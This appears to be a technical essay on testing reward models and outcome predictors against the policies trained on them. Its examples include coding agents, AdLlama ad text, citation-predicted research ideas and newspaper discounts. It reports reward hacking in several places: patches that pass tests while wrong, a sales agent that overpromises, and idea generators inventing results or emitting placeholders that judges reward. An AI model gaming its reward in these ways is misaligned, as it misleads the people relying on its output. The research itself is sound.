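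Errors on very rare outputs also have a negligible effect over a training run of fixed length. This guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, because the outputs must be exponentially rarer for their effect to stay negligible. It provides little assurance about a pitch that starts at 1% when training is long enough to raise it to 80%.

Some of the predictor's errors can help training. Suppose the average score is 0.5, a mediocre patch scores 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and an excellent patch scores 1 and has a probability of 1%. Training reinforces each patch in proportion to its probability times its score's margin over the average, which is 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the mediocre patch and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the excellent one. Training therefore concentrates on the mediocre patch and can stay there for a very long time. A predictor that wrongly gave the mediocre patch a low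 score would let the agent reach the excellent one sooner.

Shang and colleagues turned the first of these results into a new static score that ignores a ranking mistake if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as ground truth. The new score usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Calculating the score requires samples from the policy but no new outcomes. Like the rule in the robot experiments, it would treat errors on the overpromising pitch as dangerous, because the pitch scores well above the average.

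### Testing the predictor on the agent it trained

One fair defense of backtests is that the disappointing cases used poor ones. A and B looked the same because the researchers had measured only the top choice, and a fuller test on the same runs showed a difference. If the logs are suitable, a tester can use the same archive to compute AUC, calibration, and a curve of success against k, and to list errors above the policy's average, without collecting new outcomes.

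Shum and colleagues measured AUC and ECE on runs from agents that had never trained against the predictor. Both metrics are averages over those runs, so an error on a rare kind of run hardly affects them. On the logs, the sales predictor has an ECE of 0.007, well below the final SWE-RM predictor's 0.047 to 0.080. Its AUC is 0.494, but a predictor that gave the true renewal probabilities would reach only 0.506. Once 80% of conversations use the pitch, the same predictor has an ECE of 0.56 and an AUC of 0.38.

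Some evidence from real checkers supports this. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Those answers came from different models, not from one model that had trained against the checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines answers produced during training. Its stronger checker agreed with a reference panel on 92% of judgments before training. As training went on, the checker newly credited answers with meeting some criteria, and the panel rejected 15% to 28% of these new credits. That share did not rise over time. It isn't directly comparable with the 8% disagreement before training, because counting only new credits selects for cases where the checker may have changed its verdict by mistake.

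Researchers could directly test whether the predictor stays accurate during training with a simple procedure. They would save the coding agent at several points, run the tests on its new patches, and recalculate the predictor's AUC and ECE each time. Without these figures for B, its collapse may have happened because it was too inaccurate from the start or because it became less accurate as the agent changed. In the first case, a fuller backtest is enough to reject B, but in the second, a predictor could pass the same backtest and still fail.

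*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Its remedy uses audits, which add separate feedback on whether answers are correct. A coding team can audit an agent by running more tests, but a patch that passes them may still be wrong. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

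## Ad text trained on predicted clicks and tried on live users

Advertising is closer to the sales company's problem than programming is, because the outcome depends on what customers do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that writes Facebook ads. Meta trained it against a predictor of clicks, then tested it in a randomized trial with thousands of advertisers. The case includes both a backtest of the predictor and a live measurement of the policy trained against it.

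AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a Meta tool that suggests rewritten versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the same advertisement. Earlier versions of the tool used models that imitated curated examples of ad copy. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the second of these models, Imitation LLM v2, which has 7 billion parameters.

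### Learning from pairs of advertisements

The *click-through rate* is the number of clicks on an advertisement divided by its impressions, the number of times it was shown to a user. It depends on the image, the product and the audience as well as the text. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers compared versions of the same advertisement that people had written with different text but the same image, title and targeting. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each, which gave about 7 million pairs. They labeled each pair by which text had the higher click-through rate.

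The predictor gives each text a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that text A beats text B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A lead of 0.28 means a 57% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 means 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as likely as possible. The researchers also tried predicting the click-through rate itself, but that version ranked similar texts less accurately.

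They then trained the policy to maximize the average of

score − β × KL divergence − α × length.

The earlier exponential formula for the optimal policy follows from the KL penalty. The researchers added the length penalty, which grows with the number of tokens, because the model tended to write texts that were too long. If its weight α were 0.01, 28 extra tokens would cancel a score lead of 0.28.

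### The backtest and the trial

| | Backtest of the predictor | Trial of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two human-written texts for the same advertisement | Advertisers using AdLlama or Imitation LLM v2 |
| Data | Held-out pairs from past advertisements | 34,849 advertisers over ten weeks |
| Result | Correct order in about 57% of pairs | Click-through rate 6.7% higher |
| Result if useless | 50% | 0% |

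The 57% may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used held-out accuracy to choose the predictor's training settings.

The trial ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each advertiser to one of the two models, then measured clicks on all the ads the advertiser created during the trial that were meant to prompt an immediate response. The 6.7% increase was a rise in click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Its p-value was 0.0296, so if the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

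The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13% based on the published standard error. The raw rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%, but the main estimate also adjusts for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate and other characteristics. The trial is good evidence that true value rose, but it doesn't show how far predicted value had moved from true value, because the predictor's scores are not forecasts of a click-through rate.

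### Why 57% was enough

Noisy labels are part of the explanation. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 impressions. On average they receive 60 and 66 clicks, but chance typically moves each count by about eight. The worse text would win about 29% of such comparisons, so even a perfect predictor would score only 71% in the backtest. A measured accuracy of 57% would then mean that the predictor identified the truly better text 67% of the time.

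*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect with product titles on an Alibaba shopping platform. The researchers trained models directly on pairs of titles and checked how often each model gave the higher probability to the title with more clicks per view. Accuracy was 52.3% when the training data came from products with at most 100 views, and 57.6% when it came from products with more than 500.

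A predictor can also be useful for training even if it often picks the wrong ad in a pair. If scores and click-through rates both followed normal distributions, ordering 57% of pairs correctly would correspond to a correlation of 0.22. Training that raised the average score by two standard deviations would then raise the expected click-through rate by 0.44 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of click-through rate were half a percentage point, the rate would go from 3.1% to about 3.3%. The size of the shift and the half point are invented, but the example shows that a weak predictor can produce a gain as large as AdLlama's if training raises the policy's scores enough.

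Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a simple version of this problem in which every answer is either good or bad. The direction of learning depends on J, the share of good answers that the checker rewards minus the share of bad answers that it rewards. A checker that rewards 57% of good answers and 43% of bad ones has a J of 0.14. In their model, any positive J eventually leads to the same result as perfect rewards, only more slowly, while a negative J makes the policy worse. When they corrupted the rewards for a model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

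This reassurance depends on J staying positive, and Rad and colleagues note that it may drift during training. The checker in the previous section accepts every correct patch and the 40% of incorrect patches that use a trick, so its J is 0.6. Once every incorrect patch uses the trick, J is zero, but a backtest on old patches would still give 0.6. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the same point about accuracy.

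Click predictors plausibly have systematic errors of this kind. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes notifications for the video app Kuaishou. Users click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, and the researchers feared that reinforcement learning would exploit this by inventing such details. They therefore used their predictor only to choose among finished texts. They also found that a predictor with 73.58% accuracy brought in more clicks than one with 73.77%, though the difference in accuracy is too small to be much evidence of which should do better.

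Predictor accuracy of 50–59% doesn't guarantee success either. Titles from the first model that Chen and colleagues trained beat human-written titles in only 42.1% of live comparisons. Titles from an untrained model won 41.0% in a later test, so the training probably helped very little. Chen and colleagues then tested more varied titles, collected ten times as many pairs and gave reliable pairs more weight. The new model's titles won 60.2% of comparisons and raised the click-through rate by 1.11% at full traffic.

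### Longer training and a second predictor

AdLlama's score kept rising as training continued, but after a certain number of steps its texts became repetitive or irrelevant, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to overoptimization. They chose a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) using a second predictor, fitted on a different part of the data, and a small set of human judgments about which texts were better.

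A second predictor, fitted on different data, can detect chance errors in the first. If a rare phrase happened to do well in the first half of the data, training may exploit it, but a predictor fitted on the other half will probably not favor it. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this check at Meta. A language model wrote several versions of an advertisement, the first predictor ranked them, and the language model revised the best one using the ranking. The researchers repeated the revision up to three times and scored the results with both predictors.

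| Rounds of revision | Gain according to the guiding predictor | Gain according to the second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 |

After the first round, the gain changed little when measured by the guiding predictor but fell by more than half when measured by the second predictor. The researchers therefore used a single round in their live tests.

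The check fails when both predictors make the same error. Facebook's past advertisements probably contain few texts as repetitive as those an overtrained model produces. Two predictors fitted on different halves of that data would both have to extrapolate to predict how users would react to such texts, and if they share an architecture, they may well make similar predictions. The sales company would have the same problem if it split last year's conversations in two, because both predictors would probably overrate the false promise.

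The logs can also contain a bias that splitting them doesn't remove. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that advertising platforms show different advertisements to different mixes of users, even during a test. Suppose two texts are equally good, but 80% of the people who see text A come from a group that clicks on 4% of advertisements and 20% from a group that clicks on 2%, while text B gets the reverse mix. A then has a click-through rate of 3.6% and B has 2.4%, and a predictor fitted on such data will learn to score A's wording higher. AdLlama's training pairs could have this bias, because they came from a tool that automatically favored the more engaging versions.

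Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of extra predictors. If J now stands for the number of predictors, each with error variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

Averaging two predictors halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. That is about the same variance as averaging 1.1 independent predictors would give.

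They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from scores alone. If both predictors rate one text a full point above another, the text may be a point better, or both predictors may overrate it by a point. The scores are the same either way, and adding more predictors of the same kind doesn't help. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as real clicks. The human judgments used for AdLlama were also outside information. People can easily recognize repetitive text, but they can't reliably say which of two sensible texts will get more clicks.

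### What the trial leaves open

Jiang and colleagues tested only one checkpoint on live users, and they chose it after watching for signs of overoptimization. The trial therefore supports the whole procedure, including the choice of when to stop. It can't show whether the later checkpoints, which had higher scores but worse texts, would have reduced clicks or increased them by less.

AdLlama had a single round of training on past data, and the predictor was not refitted on the ads AdLlama wrote. *Interactor* (2026) describes a later search advertising system that updates its click predictor every day. A ten-week trial of one fixed model may also end before audiences tire of its style.

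Advertisers also chose which texts to run, so they could discard an irrelevant suggestion before any user saw it. By contrast, nobody reviews the sales agent's replies before the customer reads them. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad versions, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8. Meta's delivery system favors versions that perform well, so having more versions could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better. However, the measured rate includes texts that advertisers wrote themselves, which would dilute any improvement in the generated ones.

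Most advertisers want purchases, but the researchers used clicks as a proxy because purchases are much rarer and so a noisier measure. The trial compared predicted clicks with real ones, so an ad that attracts curious people who buy nothing would do well on both. *RELATE* (2026) trains ad text with an added reward based on conversions, meaning purchases or similar actions. The conversion measure improved more slowly when the training also rewarded variety.

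### How many episodes a direct trial needs

The sales company could run the same kind of trial by randomly assigning new customers to the old agent or the trained one. To detect a change in the renewal rate from p₁ to p₂, it needs about this many customers in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 50% to 55%, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. For the fall from 50% to 26% caused by overpromising, n is only about 60. Halving the difference roughly quadruples n, so a trial can detect a large drop with few customers but needs many to confirm a small improvement.

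The formula assumes that customers' decisions are independent. In the AdLlama trial, outcomes were correlated across impressions for the same advertiser, and the published regressions imply a standard error about 12 times as large as it would be if impressions were independent. If many of the sales company's customers work at the same large firms, it should assign all the customers at a firm to the same agent and recruit more customers than the formula gives.

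The company can check the predictor itself with a smaller test. It takes 200 randomly chosen conversations by the trained agent, waits for the outcomes, and subtracts the renewal rate from the predictor's average score. Because a renewal is either 0 or 1, the margin of error is at most about 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or 7 percentage points. The test is far too coarse to detect the backtest's gap of 0.7 points, but it easily detects the overpromising agent's gap of 56 points. Because the trained agent produced the conversations, the calculation needs no density ratios, but the result applies only to that version of the agent.

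Live trials can also mislead when users change their behavior in response to the agent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two writing assistants. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new assistant's excellent first answers encourage users to bring it harder work, so its overall success rate is 81%, versus the old one's 87%. Similarly, if the trained sales agent persuades more hesitant people to buy, its renewal rate among buyers could fall even though more people renew. The company should therefore count renewals among everyone it assigned to each agent.

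Lee and colleagues use a predictor only to decide what to test, then choose the winner from live results. In one trial, they sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. Ten versions were written by people and 40 by a language model with the predictor's help. The version with the highest predicted score finished 43rd. The version that performed best ranked 19th by predicted score, and its open rate was 45.1% higher than that of the best human-written version.

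The top six texts were all machine-written, but so were 40 of the 50 texts overall, so this would happen about 24% of the time even if the two kinds were equally good. Machine-written texts also won two smaller trials, by 46.7% and 36.2%. The method could therefore find strong texts even though the predictor's first choice was poor.

### What a 90-day outcome adds

Suppose 50 new customers a day enter each group. The table shows when the company would have its answer if customers decided immediately, as with a click, and if they took 90 days.

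| Test | Customers | Immediate outcome | 90-day outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 50% to 26% | 60 per group | Day 2 | Day 92 |
| Estimate the predictor's average error to within 7 points | 200 | Day 4 | Day 94 |
| Detect a rise from 50% to 55% | 1,560 per group | Day 32 | Day 122 |

Having more customers would hardly shorten the test. With 500 a day in each group, the company could recruit for the largest test in four days, but it would have no result until day 94 because outcomes take 90 days to observe. The same delay would extend a ten-week trial like AdLlama's from 70 days to 160.

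The delay matters most when each test depends on the one before. Trying five checkpoints one after another would take 160 days with immediate outcomes and 610 with a 90-day outcome. Testing all five at once alongside the old agent would take 122 days but require 9,360 customers, some of whom would get a bad agent for the whole recruitment period. Lee and colleagues limited how many people received the worse versions of their emails by sending them in three batches and giving the better versions a larger share of each new batch. With renewals as the outcome, the third batch could not start until about day 180. They caution that their approach may not suit outcomes with a long delay.

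The company also has to keep the tested agent unchanged during the wait, or the result will describe a version it has already replaced.

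## Research ideas trained on predicted citations

A research paper often needs years to collect citations, and an idea that nobody has carried out can't collect any. In 2026, two groups of researchers trained language models to propose research ideas, with predicted citations as the reward. Both predictors did well in backtests on published papers. Neither group could check its trained model's ideas against real citations, so both used other language models to judge whether the ideas had improved.

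### A tournament between eight ideas

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built Scientific Judge, a model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. They trained it on 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and were published around the same time, so neither had an advantage from its age or the size of its field. Their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count.

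They then used a version of the judge with 4 billion parameters to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker:

1. The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent paper, called the seed paper, and writes eight follow-up ideas. Each idea is a title and an abstract.
2. The judge compares every idea with each of the other seven, which makes 28 comparisons. It predicts which idea would have more citations if both were published at the same time.
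3. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.
4. Training reinforces the ideas with above-average rewards.

Suppose the eight ideas win 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Their rewards range from 1 to 0.14, and training reinforces the four ideas with at least four wins.

The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The training curve therefore can't show whether the ideas are getting better, even according to the judge. The tournament also rewards a feature only while some of the eight ideas lack it. If the judge prefers abstracts that claim a breakthrough, training will spread the claim until every abstract includes it. The claim then earns no extra reward, but training doesn't remove it.

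The backtests of the 4-billion-parameter judge gave these results:

| Test papers | Pairs | Accuracy before fitting | Accuracy after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, same fields as the fitting data | 1,000 | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Papers from 2025, the following year | 904 | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% | 56.3% |

In these figures, an answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so flipping a coin would score 25% rather than 50%. But the pairs were fairly easy. In the main test, the more-cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32. Eight ideas by one model about one seed paper probably differ much less. The judge did poorly on biology even though the more-cited paper had at least four times as many citations, which suggests the judge may be unreliable on unfamiliar material.

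### What the win rates measure

Tong and colleagues had the trained generator and its untrained version each propose an idea for each of 200 seed papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which idea would get more citations. The researchers repeated the test with 200 seed papers from August to December 2025, after the period covered by the training seeds. The table shows how often the trained generator won.

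| Generator | Judge used as reward | Seeds from January to July | Seeds from August to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | Fitted on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | Same model before fitting | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | Fitted on citations | 76.5% | 76.0% |

The larger generator's average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro themselves also rose, from about 30% to 54.2%. No humans evaluated the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of experiments limits what the evaluation can show.

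The evidence offered for the three evaluators is that their majority vote picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of pairs from the citation benchmark. If they were equally accurate on generated ideas and made their mistakes at random, a measured win rate of 81.5% would imply a true one of about 96%, because random mistakes pull the rate toward 50%. But if training only taught the generator a style that the evaluators like, without changing the ideas' quality, they could still prefer the trained version 81.5% of the time, and their accuracy on these pairs would be 50%. The 84.4% was measured on published papers, so it can't show which of these cases holds for generated ideas.

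Like the second predictor that Meta used for advertisements, the evaluators are separate from the reward judge but may share its preferences, especially as they received the same prompt. The table gives some reason to suspect this. On the earlier seeds, training against a judge that had never been fitted on citation data raised the win rate from 50% to 73.0%, and fitting the judge on 720,341 pairs added another 8.5 points. Most of the measured gain on those seeds therefore came from optimizing for an ordinary language model's preferences, which may or may not have made the ideas more citable.

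*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested language models on material closer to the generator's output. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance.

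The ground truth there is expert opinion instead of citations, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether the 84.4% from finished papers would hold for proposals that a model wrote and nobody tried. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question put too much weight on how well each answers it. Scientific Judge makes a similar comparison between ideas for the same seed paper. Human evaluation wouldn't be an easy substitute, since the researchers' estimated agreement before discussion was only 53%.

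### Predicting impact for a given goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticize Scientific Judge's training data and reward. The data record only which paper in each pair has more citations, not how many more. The pairs also combine papers with different research goals, so the judge may rely on a topic's popularity or on how an abstract phrases its results. The reward doesn't explicitly score how valuable an idea is for a particular goal.

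For their own system, the researchers started with about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. They had a language model write separate descriptions of each paper's goal and idea, and instructed it to leave out results and comparisons with earlier work. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, with at most 0.32 in the lowest class and at least 40 in the highest. They used half the papers to fit the predictor and the other half to train and test the generator.

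The predictor takes a goal and an idea and outputs a class, which becomes a reward of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5. The generator first learned to imitate the historical ideas, then generated four ideas for each goal during reinforcement learning.

On 7,496 held-out papers, the predictor predicted the correct class 48.0% of the time and was within one class 90.6% of the time. Random guessing would be correct about 20% of the time. GPT-5 scored 27.7% without any fitting, and the best simple model based on word frequencies scored 36.15%.

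Part of their criticism applies to this predictor too. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the fitting data aren't designed to show how different ideas for the same goal fared. The word-frequency model scored 34.46% from the goal alone, almost as much as with the idea included. Like the coding predictor based only on issue difficulty, a predictor that relied on the goal alone would pass much of this backtest but give the generator nothing to learn from. Kale and colleagues' predictor does much better than word frequencies, but the backtest doesn't show how well it ranks ideas for the same goal.

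Tong and colleagues come closer to such a test. They matched 245 pairs of papers by abstract similarity and 541 by author, subfield and date. Fitting Scientific Judge improved its accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points, so it had learned more than broad topic and reputation.

### Comparing generated ideas with historical ones

Kale and colleagues tried to make their evaluation less circular by using historical ideas as a reference. For each of 7,472 goals, an evaluator received the goal, the real paper's idea and citation class, and a generated idea. It judged whether the generated idea's expected contribution was at least comparable to the real idea's. The *impact rate* is the percentage of generated ideas that passed.

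| Evaluator | Untrained generator | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

This design removes some of the circularity because the evaluators are not the reward model and can use the citation class, a real outcome, as a standard. An evaluator that would have rated a dull-sounding but influential paper poorly now has evidence that other researchers valued it.

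But only one side of each comparison has a known outcome. The evaluator still has to predict the generated idea's impact, and the impact rate for the same ideas can be 19.90% or 81.80% depending on the evaluator, so the rate itself means little. All three evaluators rank the reinforcement-learning version highest, which is evidence that training changed the ideas in a way that several models rate higher. However, all three come from OpenAI, so they may share biases.

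Using separate papers for the predictor and the generator prevents the predictor from rewarding an idea because it memorized the corresponding paper during fitting. It does not help if the predictor and the evaluators both overrate the same style.

The researchers also report a score that gives more credit for matching highly cited papers, with weights from 1 to 5. Even if all 3,860 successes by majority vote were against the least-cited papers available, the average score would be about 0.93. The published figure is 0.763, which is too low to have come from the stated formula.

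People helped choose the instructions for extracting goals and ideas from papers, but they did not judge the generated ideas. Kale and colleagues could have tested the evaluators by having them judge historical ideas and comparing the verdicts with citations. They report no such test, and even that test would cover only ideas that somebody had carried out.

### Why a later date is not enough

Scientific Judge was 80.9% accurate on papers from 2025, which suggests that a judge fitted on older papers can still recognize what the field values as research fashions change. The test also limits leakage. Accuracy was still 80.4% on papers from September to December 2025, all published after the underlying language model was released. But the test changes only the date of the papers. When a generator is trained against the judge, the generator writes the abstracts, and the research they describe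 may not have been done.

| Test | Who chose and wrote up the idea | Had anyone carried it out? | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backtest | Researchers | Yes | Citations |
| Later-date test | Researchers | Yes | Citations |
| Evaluation with later seed papers | The trained generator | No | None |

A published paper has been through several rounds of selection. Its authors thought the idea worth their time, tried it, and usually got a result they considered worth reporting. They then wrote the abstract knowing the result. A generated abstract can look the same even if nobody has chosen the idea or tried it.

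Suppose that 10% of ideas produce a large improvement when tried, and that papers reporting such an improvement average 50 citations while other papers average 5. A judge that forecasts 50 citations for any abstract claiming a large improvement is then accurate on published papers, regardless of their publication date. Now suppose a generator writes that claim into every abstract. If its ideas are as good as other people's, only 10% will deliver the improvement. The judge will forecast 50 citations for every idea, but papers that carry out the ideas would average 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5.

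Better coverage would not fix this error, because an identical abstract has a different expected outcome when nobody has obtained the result it reports. The limit based on density ratios doesn't apply either, because it assumes that an episode's expected outcome doesn't depend on which policy produced it. Kale and colleagues removed results from the fitting data, which helps with this particular claim, but their descriptions still come from methods that people had built and refined, often after discarding versions that failed.

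An optimized-policy test would require outcomes for the trained generator's own ideas. Researchers could carry out a random sample of ideas generated before and after training, without knowing which were which, and then wait for citations. They could learn something much sooner by checking whether the experiments produce the results the abstracts claim.

### Features a generator could exaggerate

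Some exaggerations have already appeared in a related system. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to answer research questions taken from published papers. A language-model judge compared each idea with the real paper's abstract and rewarded it if the core method matched. The generator learned to write excessively long ideas, irrelevant details or vague generalities, and to output a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge sometimes filled in the missing idea while reasoning, then gave the reward because its own version matched the abstract.

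The table separates what researchers have documented from what is still conjecture.

| Feature | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Excess length, irrelevant detail, vagueness, placeholders | Documented during training | Salimi and colleagues saw them with a reward for matching a paper, not for citations |
| Results that nobody obtained | Documented in sample ideas, but an increase through training is conjecture | Tong and colleagues' samples contain them both before and after training |
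| More modules and technical detail | Increase documented, exaggeration conjectured | Kale and colleagues describe the change as an improvement |
| Memorable names for methods | Names documented, increase conjectured | One evaluator called a trained idea "better-branded" |
| Fashionable topics and broad applicability | Conjectured | Evaluators often gave these as reasons for their choices |
| Links to famous models or companies | Conjectured | Scientific Judge cited "brand power" when comparing published papers |

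In both papers, at least one sample idea from the trained generator includes invented results. Tong and colleagues ask in their prompt for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and one idea accordingly includes the claim that its method "outperforms fixed-tool baselines". Kale and colleagues forbid such claims in their prompt, but one of their trained generator's ideas still includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets. The untrained generator's idea for the same goal contains no such claim. Results would normally have been removed from the historical idea used for comparison, so the invented results could give the generated idea an unfair advantage.

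A judge's written reasons are weak evidence of what it rewards. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to choose the better of two research ideas after reasoning about them. Late in training, its output shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the answer and the required format. Its reward still recovered to its earlier level, so the model didn't need the written reasoning to make its choices.

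Researchers would get better evidence by editing the ideas. They could delete a claimed result or replace a catchy name with a plain one, leave the method unchanged, and run the judge again. If the verdict often changes, the generator can increase its reward without improving its ideas. This test needs no citation data, so they could run it before training.

Salimi and colleagues improved their judge by testing it on 177 examples collected across training runs and labeled by seven experts. When the judge used a single prompt, experts rejected 15% of the ideas it rewarded. A version in which several language models debated each idea had no false positives. These examples came from generators under training, so they are more informative than published papers would be. But the researchers also used them to compare versions of the judge, so the absence of false positives is probably too optimistic.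 The labels record whether an idea matches a known paper, and experts could not label future citations in the same way.

### Matching ideas to later papers

A retrospective check can use real outcomes without anyone carrying out the ideas. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 ideas in ten areas of AI research, using literature from before June 2023. Half came from a system that retrieved earlier papers and half from the model alone. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches.

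The match depends on the similarity between numerical representations of the texts. Each matching paper gets a score of 0.6 times its citation count (scaled from 0 to 1), plus 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference. An idea gets the score of its best match, or zero if no paper matches.

| Measure | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas matching at least one later paper | 81% | 42% |
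| Average score from matched papers | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Average overall rating from a language model, out of 10 | 7.44 | 7.40 |

The language model rated two sets of ideas almost the same, although the matching method separated them clearly. Among the ideas written with retrieval, those that the model rated higher for expected impact or novelty tended to score lower on matching, with rank correlations of −0.225 and −0.29 respectively. Jiang concludes that optimizing a generator against such ratings could produce impressive but empty ideas.

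An unusual idea is less likely to resemble any published paper, which makes the novelty result less surprising. The scores also measure little about citations. The median score with retrieval was 0.403, which suggests that a typical idea earned 0.4 for matching a conference paper and almost nothing for its citations. Ideas with retrieval matched nine papers on average, against 3.3 without, so they had more chances to match one from a leading conference. The ratio between the average scores also varied with the similarity threshold, from 1.1 at a loose threshold to 3.8 at a strict one.

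Research from the test period may also have leaked into the language model, because its knowledge extended to December 2023, six months into the time it was supposed to predict. One of the matches Jiang highlights, an image-generation method called IP-Adapter, appeared in August 2023, before that cutoff.

With a cleaner cutoff, this kind of check could show whether a trained generator's ideas resemble work that other researchers later pursue and cite. It can't show how many citations the generated idea itself would have received. A similar paper may succeed because of better execution or well-known authors, and an excellent idea scores zero if nobody else pursues it. A generator trained on matching scores might also learn to propose whatever is already popular.

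Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues report a check of this kind. Kale and colleagues took their goals from papers published by 2024, which their language model may already have seen. Scientific Thinker is a better candidate for such a check because its seed papers date from 2025. For an idea based on a July 2025 paper, a 30-month window closes in January 2028.

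## Newspaper subscriber offers chosen by predicted long-term revenue

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used predicted revenue to choose which *Boston Globe* subscribers got a discount, then checked the choice against 18 months of actual revenue. Neither citation study could compare its trained generator with real outcomes in this way, but the discount policy is much simpler than those generators.

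### Who should get a discount

The newspaper's digital subscribers paid $6.93 a week. A discount may persuade a subscriber to stay, but the newspaper loses money if that person would have stayed anyway. Charging $4.99 a week for eight weeks costs the newspaper (6.93 − 4.99) × 8 = $15.52. The newspaper wanted to maximize revenue over three years, but it could not have improved its offers in the meantime if it had waited three years for each result.

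The researchers ran two randomized experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2018 | July 2019 |
| Subscribers | About 45,000 | About 95,000 |
| Offers | $4.99 a week for 8 weeks | Thank-you email; $20 gift card; $5.99 for 4 weeks; $5.99, $4.99 or $3.99 for 8 weeks |
| Subscribers assigned an offer | 806 | 5,688 |

In the first experiment, subscribers with a higher predicted risk of cancelling had a higher chance of getting the discount. The chance never exceeded 50% and was below 2% for more than 80% of subscribers, but it was never zero. The risk model identified only 60 of 265 cancellations in a test sample, but its mistakes could not bias the experiment because the researchers knew each subscriber's exact probability of getting the discount. The sales company has no record of such probabilities for last year's staff, who chose their own words.

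### Combining early signals into a surrogate index

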